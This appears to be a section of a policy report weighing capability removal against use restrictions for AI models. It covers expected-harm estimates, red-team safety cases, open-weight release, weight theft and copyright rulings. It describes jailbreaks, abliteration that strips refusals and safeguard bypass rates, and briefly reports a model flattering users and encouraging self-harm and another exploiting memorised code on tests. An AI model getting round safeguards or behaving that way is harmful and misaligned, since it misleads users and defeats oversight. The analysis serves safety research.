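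Smaller improvements may achieve almost nothing. With 10,000 attempts, halving q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.001 to 0.0005 lowers the chance of at least one success only from 99.995% to 99.3%. With 100 attempts, the same improvement nearly halves that chance, from 9.5% to 4.9%. Restrictions therefore help most against a catastrophe that few people are trying to cause. A developer can also improve a restriction after it fails to stop a fraud, but doing so after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent the harm.

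Knowing that a capability involves hacking doesn't show whether one successful misuse is enough to cause severe harm. Most break-ins to computer systems harm one organisation, but an attack that spreads by itself or shuts down a power grid could harm millions of people. A developer may need to treat the two differently.

### When the harm adds up

For fraud and routine hacking, the developer can multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and by h, the average harm from each success:

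expected harm = n × q × h

If criminals make a million attempts, 0.1% of them succeed and each success costs a victim $2,000, the expected loss is $2 million. Halving the success rate saves $1 million, and halving it again saves another $500,000. However many people are trying, a tighter restriction reduces the expected harm in proportion to the drop in the success rate.

The developer can also learn from these failures. Victims complain and banks notice patterns, so the developer can close accounts and retrain its classifiers before most of the year's losses occur. Courts and insurers can compensate some of the victims. A restriction that fails 1% of the time may be adequate for fraud, even if fraud causes larger total losses than a rare disaster would.

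### Comparing removal with restriction

A developer should remove a capability when the harm this prevents, beyond what restriction would prevent, is greater than the benefits it destroys plus the cost of doing it:

harm under restriction − harm under removal > benefits lost + cost of removal

The estimate of harm should include only marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to what people can already do without it. The benefits lost by removing a capability should include only those that a restriction would have preserved. A strict classifier also blocks legitimate work, as Anthropic's biology safeguards did at first, so removal may lose fewer benefits than it seems to.

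Here is an example for one year of a hosted model, in which all the numbers are invented. Twenty people make a serious attempt to get help with a pandemic virus, and each has a 1% chance of getting past the restrictions. Anyone who succeeds has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outbreak that would not have happened otherwise, and the outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm under restriction is:

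20 × 0.01 × 0.001 × $1 trillion = $200 million

The chance of an outbreak is so small here that multiplying gives almost the same answer as the formula for at least one success. Suppose that removal would reduce this harm by $150 million, to $50 million. Some harm would remain because people could find papers elsewhere and paste them into the prompt. If removal also destroyed $80 million worth of useful research and cost $20 million to carry out, it would be worth doing, with a net benefit of $50 million.

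Different assumptions can easily change the answer. If better classifiers halved the chance of getting past the restrictions, the harm would be $100 million under restriction and, assuming the same proportion, $25 million under removal. Removal would prevent only $75 million of harm, less than its $100 million cost, so the developer should keep the capability and restrict its use. But if the developer could also give vetted researchers a specialist copy of the model for $10 million, and this reduced the lost research to $20 million, the total cost of removal would fall to $50 million and removal would again be the better choice.

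For fraud, the rule almost always favours restriction. A model that couldn't write a convincing email would be useless to most paying users, so the lost benefits would far outweigh any losses that removal prevented.

### Turning expert testing into an estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate some of these numbers by testing its restrictions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper's example covers one hypothetical danger from a hosted model, in which a novice with less than $30,000 spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

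Experts in the relevant danger first write a set of requests that someone trying to cause the harm would need the model to answer. Paid testers then try to get those answers despite the safeguards. The developer records how long each tester takes and grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from a model without safeguards. To make sure the testers try hard, the developer pays large bonuses for success and chooses people who don't own shares in the company.

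The tests produce a curve showing how long it takes to get a given number of answers. The developer uses it to work out how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Suppose a novice needs 300 answers and can use ten a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards adds a quarter of a day per answer, the total rises to 30 + 75 = 105 days, and many people would give up before then.

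To turn the delay into a risk, Clymer and colleagues ask experts to estimate how many people try each year (a), how much damage a success does (D), and how long people are willing to keep trying. They then calculate the expected harm per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how many people are willing to spend that long. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Safeguards lower this average by increasing the time needed to reach any given chance of success. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model and again with no model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

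Under this approach, q grows with effort, which is more realistic than assuming a fixed chance per attempt. A developer could also use the approach to compare the two remedies by giving testers a filtered model and measuring how long they take to find and supply the missing knowledge.

A developer can use the same model to estimate how much time it has to respond if its safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the AI to answer any question. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because attackers still needed time to act on the answers. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore respond in time.

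That reassurance no longer holds if a few answers are enough to enable the harm, or if someone can cause it within days. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for such dangers, and they leave the fast ones as an open problem. They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It covers only novices, so a developer would need a separate argument about trained virologists or governments.

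### Where the formulas go wrong

Attempts are rarely independent. If someone posts a working jailbreak online, thousands of people can use it, and if nobody finds one, they may all fail. Suppose 1,000 attempts have an average success rate of 0.1%. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If instead they all succeed when a universal jailbreak exists and all fail otherwise, the chance of at least one success is only 0.1%. The expected loss from fraud is the same in both cases, but with a shared jailbreak the losses all come at once. Real attempts fall somewhere between these extremes.

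Attackers who keep trying learn what the classifier blocks, so their hundredth attempt may have a much better chance than their first. The average success rate can also be low even if a few skilled people succeed often.

Bans lower the number of attempts. If a developer closes an account after five failed attempts and q is 0.001, the owner has a 0.5% chance of success before losing the account, and would need 200 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. Bans help more when it is harder to open another account. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing this difficulty separately, by having a second team try to get around the identity checks, and adding the time this takes to the main result. Testers can't use illegal methods, such as buying a stolen identity, so the developer would have to estimate the effect of those.

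Getting an answer from a model is also only one step towards causing harm. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes, for example, that whether someone can make a toxic molecule depends on what they know as well as on what the model provides. With q = 0.001, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly lead to a catastrophe if every successful answer caused one, but the chance falls to about 1% if only one successful answer in 1,000 does.

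But the same point can also mean the danger is larger than it looks. A user who already has a recipe may need the model only to explain one difficult step or supply one harmless-looking fact about a chemical reaction. Testers who count only plainly dangerous answers would miss this kind of help and set q too low.

The numbers are least reliable for rare disasters. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate how often a model's help leads to one. The invented example used a chance of 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 are just as easy to defend. The expected harm under restriction would be $2 billion at 1 in 100 and $2 million at 1 in 100,000.

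A developer can still use the rule by calculating how high the chance must be for removal to be worthwhile. In the original example, it must be above 1 in 1,500. Experts who can't agree on an exact number may still agree on whether the chance is above or below that threshold. The drawbacks of removal are easier to measure, since the developer can train small models on filtered data and ask researchers which tasks the models can no longer help with.

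One objection to this reasoning is that a sufficiently terrible imagined disaster could justify removing almost any capability. Clymer and colleagues similarly note that cautious assumptions can end in "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. But a developer that waits for good evidence about pandemics may not get it until one has happened. The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on how much usefulness the model would lose. A plausible route to catastrophe is enough reason to remove detailed virology knowledge that few customers use, but not to weaken a model's programming or general reasoning.

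### Images that a model should never have seen

The number of attempts matters much less when merely having the material is wrong. A photograph of child sexual abuse is a record of a crime against a real child, and possessing a copy is itself a crime in most countries. A developer can't justify training on such photographs by promising to block requests for them. Bogen and colleagues give child sexual abuse material as an area where removal may be necessary but not enough.

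Removing harmful material from the training data may not be enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. An image model that has learned what children look like from family photographs, and what sexual images look like from legal pornography, may be able to produce sexual images of children without having been trained on any. Bogen and colleagues describe a harmless example. CommonCanvas is an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures. Its training data included Mickey Mouse only in people's own photographs, taken for instance at Disney World, yet it can draw a cartoon that closely resembles him.

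To prevent such combinations, a developer has to leave out one of the two capabilities. Pornography is the better one to omit, because most users don't need it, while a model that couldn't draw children would be much less useful to illustrators, teachers and families. If the weights are public, however, someone else can train the model to produce pornography.

British legislators have concentrated on tools built to create sexual images of children. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, proposed a sentence of up to five years for making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create such images. That wording covers a model fine-tuned for this purpose, but not a general model that could be misused for it. Testing general models is difficult because a successful test produces an illegal image. In November 2025, the government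 proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection groups carry out such tests.

### Personal data

A model can also memorise someone's address or medical history from its training data. European law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data, but it is less clear when this right applies to a trained model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each case separately.

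Enzai's *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models* explains that a model counts as anonymous if there is little chance of either identifying the people whose data went into it or extracting their data by asking it questions. An anonymous model isn't subject to the EU's data protection rules. The Board's opinion doesn't bind companies, but Enzai expects regulators to follow it.

Whether a model contains personal data in the legal sense therefore depends partly on how easily someone can extract that data. As with the other questions in this section, a developer may need to test the model against determined attackers, in this case to show that it is anonymous.

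Deleting the data and retraining the model doesn't fully protect people either. Bogen and colleagues point out that a retrained model might still produce a deleted phone number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. It might also guess someone's illness from their age and address, using what it learned about similar people. Deletion is still the right remedy if someone objects that the company used their data without consent. If they object to what the model reveals, the developer needs to restrict its answers.

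Restricting a model's use can require the company to keep data that a person wanted it to delete. For example, a filter may need to store a phone number in order to block it. The EU's highest court accepted something similar in 2019, when it required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU without necessarily deleting the information from its storage.

### Song lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

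Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a copyrighted work. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports GEMA's claim that the chatbot repeated large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple questions. In November 2025, the Munich court largely upheld GEMA's claims for damages, information, and an order to stop. It ruled that both memorising the lyrics in the model and reproducing them in answers infringed copyright, according to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*.

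No developer can easily remove nine songs from a finished model. The court accepted that this was difficult for OpenAI but still held the company responsible for preventing further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that in practice a company might have to combine filters with licences or with retraining for future versions. Licensing is possible here, unlike for the other dangers in this section, because a song's owner can make its presence in the model lawful by agreeing to it.

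A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model. Getty Images argued that importing the model into the UK infringed copyright in its photographs. The judge found that the model's weights didn't store the photographs and weren't an infringing copy (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

The two judgments conflict less than they appear to, because the courts considered different arguments and evidence. GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have broken the law. It didn't claim that the model contained copies of its photographs, as Faegre Drinker (2025) explains.

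Both cases are still under appeal. OpenAI's appeal will probably depend on whether memorisation counts as reproduction, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and the judge who granted it said the point could have far-reaching effects on AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that Getty had taken its argument to the Court of Appeal that month.

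In July 2026, the Munich court ruled the same way again, ordering Suno, a company whose AI generates music, to pay damages in another case brought by GEMA (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a picture or song imperfectly but still counts as a copy (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).

The EU's highest court may not settle the question soon. Two of the four questions before it in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google concern training. Maciej Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges to treat those two as hypothetical and not answer them. He also gave provisional views in case the judges disagree, including that training involves reproducing the works used.

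The Advocate General's main advice concerned articles that a chatbot finds on the web while answering. A company may infringe publishers' rights by retrieving and reusing them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Removing the articles from the model's weights wouldn't prevent this, because the chatbot fetches them when a user asks a question.

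### What courts can ask of a developer

These disputes affect the choice of remedy because they determine whether a restriction can make a model lawful. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model contains a copy of a work once someone could reconstruct a substantial part of it almost exactly. On this view, memorisation happens during training, whether or not a user extracts the work. A filter would prevent copies in the model's answers but leave the copy in the weights.

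Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to take a more practical approach and find that a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely result under current law. This approach could make restrictions more valuable to a company that hosts its model, because a good filter makes extraction harder. A filter would help much less for a model with open weights.

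Distribution could matter in the UK for a different reason. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability AI's weights enter the country only when someone there downloads them, because the web version runs on servers abroad. If Getty won its appeal, Stability AI might therefore avoid liability by offering only the web version.

If the law requires removal, judges need to specify what must be removed. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a company that deletes every official picture of Spider-Man and retrains the model. The model may still learn his appearance from photographs of people in Halloween costumes, and a filter that blocks images of him must be able to recognise him.

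They conclude that judges and regulators should ask for reasonable efforts rather than perfect results. For example, a regulator might expect a company to remove certain data and block closely related answers. A company that had done both properly wouldn't face an enormous fine if its model still occasionally produced something similar. How much effort is reasonable would depend on the area of law and what is technically possible.

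A standard of reasonable effort works well for most copyright and privacy complaints, because each failure usually harms a limited number of people and a court can order compensation afterwards. Developers still have good reason to remove specific works before training. A developer that can find the copies on other websites can leave out nine songs with almost no loss to the model's usefulness. Reasonable effort is a much weaker safeguard against a pandemic, because a developer could follow every accepted practice and a single successful misuse could still cause one.

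## Whether release can be undone, and how the model is distributed

A developer can repair a failed safeguard only while it controls the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

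### From internal use to open weights

A developer has several options between keeping a model private and publishing its weights. The table lists them from most to least developer control.

| Form of distribution | Who holds the weights | What the developer can do if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | Stop using the model or retrain it |
| Hosted access for vetted partners | The developer or a cloud provider | Cut off a partner it knows by name |
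| Hosted access for the public | The developer or a cloud provider | Tighten safeguards, ban users, withdraw the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The developer or a cloud provider | All of the above, and delete a customer's altered version |
| Weights on a customer's machines | A known customer | Demand deletion or sue |
| Open weights | Anyone | Publish a safer version and hope people switch |

With hosted fine-tuning, a customer supplies training examples, and the developer uses them to train a private version of the model and runs it for that customer. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers used such services to get harmful behaviour from a model. But the developer can still inspect the training examples and run classifiers on the altered model's answers.

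A developer loses the most control when the weights leave its machines. If a bank runs the model on its own computers, the developer has a contract but can't check whether the bank has made other copies. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French AI company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models online. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later.

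Open-weight models can come with licences, but these mostly protect the developer's business, and a criminal would ignore them. For example, according to TechInformed, the licence for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but exempts internal use from this requirement.

The permanence of open weights is also part of their appeal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can run an open model without sending data to its developer, and can build on it knowing that nobody will change or retire it.

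### Theft and copying

A hosted model's weights can be stolen. Mistral and Meta had given their weights to outsiders before they leaked, so those leaks weren't thefts from a hosted model. Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed thefts of hosted models, but that is weak evidence of good security, because a spy agency that copied the weights would keep quiet about it and the company might never find out.

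*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of attacking the systems that hold weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave those systems, which slows theft because the weights are so large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. With a limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need 16 days to copy the model over the network. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way.

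Theft matters to the choice of remedy because it makes every restriction useless. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will steal a model, and expects $1 billion of harm if that happens. Theft then adds $50 million to the expected harm under restriction. The developer can reduce that figure by improving security or removing the capability, but not by improving classifiers.

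Distillation, which here means training another model on the hosted model's answers, produces a less complete copy. In *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of American ones. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its estimate is not neutral. Anthropic bans the accounts it catches, but according to PPC Land, a trade publication, it has admitted that it can often identify those accounts only after a lot of copying.

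Refusals and classifiers can keep a hosted model's most dangerous answers out of the data used to train a copy. They can't stop the copy from learning general skills, and Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that even training on answers that pass a leading model's safeguards can teach a model hazardous chemistry. If the hosted model had never learned the dangerous material, the copy would have less to learn from its answers.

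### Why waiting has a value

Economists studied irreversible decisions long before anyone released a language model. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. People can preserve the area this year and still build on it next year, but they can't undo building on it. Arrow and Fisher showed that comparing average benefits and costs makes building look better than it is, because the comparison leaves out the value of what people might learn by waiting, which economists call option value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

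The same reasoning applies to publishing weights. Here is an example over two years, with invented numbers. Publishing the weights instead of hosting the model brings $60 million of extra benefits a year. There is a 30% chance that the model has a capability that will do $150 million of harm a year once the weights are public. By the end of the first year, the developer will know whether the model has that capability.

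Publishing now is worth an average of 60 − 0.3 × 150 = $15 million a year, or $30 million over two years, so it is better than never publishing. The developer does better still by hosting the model for a year and then publishing only if the capability turns out to be harmless. This is worth nothing in the first year and an average of 0.7 × 60 = $42 million in the second.

The developer might also be able to publish a filtered model straight away. Suppose the filtered model lacks the capability and keeps $50 million of the yearly benefits. If the capability turns out to be harmless, the developer can publish the full model in the second year.

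| Choice | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the full model now | $15 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| Host it for a year, then decide | $0 | $42 million | $42 million |
| Publish a filtered model now, then decide about the full one | $50 million | $57 million | $107 million |

Filtering is the best option when a release can't be undone, because the developer can still correct it later by teaching the model the missing subject or publishing the full version. The developer can't recall a full model after publishing it.

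Filtering would do much worse if it destroyed most of the benefits and attackers could easily restore what it removed. If the filtered model brought only $10 million of benefits a year and still allowed half the harm, the total would fall to $10 million, which is worse than publishing the full model now. Filtering out hacking skills might have this result, because they overlap with ordinary programming.

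Waiting helps only if the developer learns something. In the example, the developer was certain to find out within a year whether the capability was harmful. If the chance of finding out were below about 56%, publishing the full model now would be better than hosting it for a year.

In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it judged the model to be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model. Two weeks is long enough to test what a model can do, but too short to see how attackers would use it or to fix much of the software it could attack.

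Waiting also loses value if another company publishes a similar model in the meantime. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated a gap of about four months for GLM-5.3. Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI estimated six to seven months for the same model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

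A company that hosts a model with a hacking capability instead of releasing its weights may therefore delay the spread of that capability by only about half a year. The delay is still useful if defenders have the model in the meantime. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that giving defenders this time was the purpose of releasing Claude Mythos Preview first to organisations that maintain critical software.

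### The argument for removal before open release

The argument for removing a dangerous capability before publishing a model's weights depends on four claims:

- Nobody can recall the copies.
- Users can strip the restrictions from them.
- The capability would add serious harm to what people can already do.
- Removing it would cost defenders less than the harm it prevented.

Supporters of open weights mostly accept that nobody can recall copies of published weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that altered versions are hard to trace.

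A released model can become harder to use even if copies of it are permanent. No ordinary home computer can hold Kimi K3 in memory, so most people reach it through hosting companies, which could stop offering it. Casper and colleagues agree that this can make a model much less accessible. A model's hacking skills also become somewhat less useful as companies fix their software. But a well-funded group can rent enough machines to run Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3 is only about a ninth of its size. Knowledge of how to make a biological virus more dangerous would stay useful for much longer than knowledge of a particular software flaw.

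There is good evidence that users can strip restrictions from open weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the safeguards that come with GLM-5.2's weights (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It found that the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers used published jailbreaks, but refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that had no stated malicious purpose. CAISI adds that someone running the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards anyway. One way is abliteration, which alters the weights to suppress the internal signal that leads to a refusal.

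Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks using simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told the reporters that such measures are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

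Researchers may yet find protections that users can't strip out, perhaps by building on methods such as gradient sealing. Such protections would count as removing the capability rather than restricting its use.

### How much harm a release adds

The claim about added harm is harder to establish. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that the right measure is marginal risk, and they propose six steps for estimating it:

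1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the increase.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. In two examples, they judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws at the time, but a lot from fake sexual images of real people. The first judgement is out of date because models have since become far better at hacking.

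OpenAI estimated marginal risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and had it practise on hacking challenges. The resulting models were weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss increased biological capabilities slightly at most. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

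This was a stronger test than asking the finished model dangerous questions, because it measured what an attacker could train the model to do. But it could use only the methods and data available in 2025. Someone who kept a copy of gpt-oss can now train it with better methods, or on answers from much stronger models, and OpenAI can't undo the release.

Thinking Machines made a similar assessment of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it described in July 2026. It tested what the models knew about dangerous subjects and whether they could use that knowledge. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Among them, FAR.AI looked for dangerous skills in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive people or sabotage their work. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both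 models to see how dangerous they could become.

Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It didn't treat matching those models as sufficient evidence of safety, and also considered whether Inkling might make the same capabilities easier to use, for instance because people can customise it and give it images and sound as well as text.

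### When the baseline keeps rising

When each new model is compared with existing ones, a series of small steps can add up to a large increase in risk that nobody approved, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each of ten models makes an attacker 5% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but by the tenth release the attacker is 63% more likely to succeed than at the start.

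A single reckless release can have the same effect in one step. Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, any company could publish a model equally good at hacking and report almost no marginal risk.

One remedy is to also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before the first model in the series. This shows how much risk has built up, but it isn't enough for a single developer to decide what to do. If attackers already have an equally good model, withholding another prevents little harm, however high the total risk has become. The fixed baseline is more useful to a government or an industry body that can influence many developers at once. A single developer should still consider the ways its model would be cheaper, easier to use or easier to modify than the ones attackers have.

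### What independent testers found in late 2026

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Moonshot released it as a hosted model but before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so in 20 tasks on average.

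The agencies also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the agencies concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly protected systems once someone had given it network access.

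GLM-5.3 followed in August. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment with somewhat different tests, OpenAI's hosted model GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

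Anthropic's own tests showed a much smaller gap. GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, and Mythos did so in 14%. The results may differ because developing an attack on one flaw is a shorter task than breaking into a network and moving through it. AISI likewise found GLM-5.2 further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, although it had fewer long tests.

Some tests may overstate what a model can do with unfamiliar software. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, so it may have noticed what had changed instead of working out what was wrong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

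These results suggest that removing hacking skills from a new open model would prevent little harm if the model were no stronger than GLM-5.3, but more if it were as strong as GPT-6 Astra. A developer could begin by leaving out training that deliberately builds the skill, such as the practice at finding flaws that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3. Someone else could add that practice later, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, but would have to build the exercises and pay for the training.

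The tests provide much less evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. A developer estimating the marginal risk of a model's detailed knowledge of virology would need to know whether existing open models already give accurate help.

### What defenders would lose

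The claim that removal would prevent more harm than it would cause defenders is the most disputed of the four, and it was central to a public argument in July 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. According to PPC Land, officials had discussed cutting off Chinese AI companies' access to American technology and making US companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches.

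On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other organisations published an open letter asking policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Google and OpenAI didn't sign at first but did so that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

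The letter gives economic reasons for open weights, such as lower costs, more competition and less dependence on a single supplier. It also argues that open weights make people safer, because defenders need models with similar capabilities if attackers use advanced AI, and because many independent teams can find and repair more flaws than a few companies can. The signatories add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

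Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good, and agreed with the letter that open models widen access and give customers more control. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing to stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

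He rejected the letter's claims about safety, and thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

Both sides had commercial interests. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Many of the signatories make money when more companies run their own models. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft rents out computers. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't show which side is right.

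The two sides disagree less about removal than about most other points. The letter opposes prohibiting open weights, but a developer can still publish weights after removing a dangerous capability. Amodei mentioned modular training as a promising way to make open models safer. With it, a developer could publish the core of a model and withhold the module for a dangerous subject.

Defenders would arguably lose a lot if cybersecurity capabilities were removed. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools without relying on a few closed companies for access. Many such teams would struggle to qualify for the trusted-access programmes of American companies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself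 during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more.

Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. Public weights don't help a hospital that has nobody to install the repairs, but they do help a skilled volunteer who maintains software the hospital uses. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

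In biology too, researchers would lose something if a capability were removed. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test question about separating human from microbial DNA in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. All the open-weight models answered, and an expert scored the best of them 85% for quality, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. The test had only one question and one judge, but it shows that open models can be useful to scientists when a hosted model's classifiers block their questions. A filter that removed only detailed virology might leave models able to answer such questions, but a broader one might not.

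Together, the four claims make a strong case for removing detailed virology knowledge before publishing a model's weights, provided that existing open models don't already give the same help. Few people need the knowledge, defences take years to build, and a developer can give specialists a hosted version that keeps it. The case for removing the ability to find software flaws is weaker, because many defenders could use it and filtering might make the model worse at ordinary programming.

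Thinking Machines suggests widening access in stages for a model that is much better at hacking than those already public. A developer could start by giving access to vetted defenders, then offer monitored public access and hosted fine-tuning, and publish the weights once the evidence supports it. Each stage gives defenders time to repair the flaws the model can find, so the same weights may be safer to publish a year later. This delay helps less against a dangerous virus, because a year may not be long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

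## What company safety frameworks and AI laws require

Most leading AI developers have written safety frameworks, in which they name the capabilities they will test for, set thresholds, and describe the measures they will take if a model crosses one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve of these frameworks. Some governments now require them by law. The frameworks and laws in this section require developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level but let them choose how, and none requires them to remove a capability from the weights.

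### What each company's thresholds trigger

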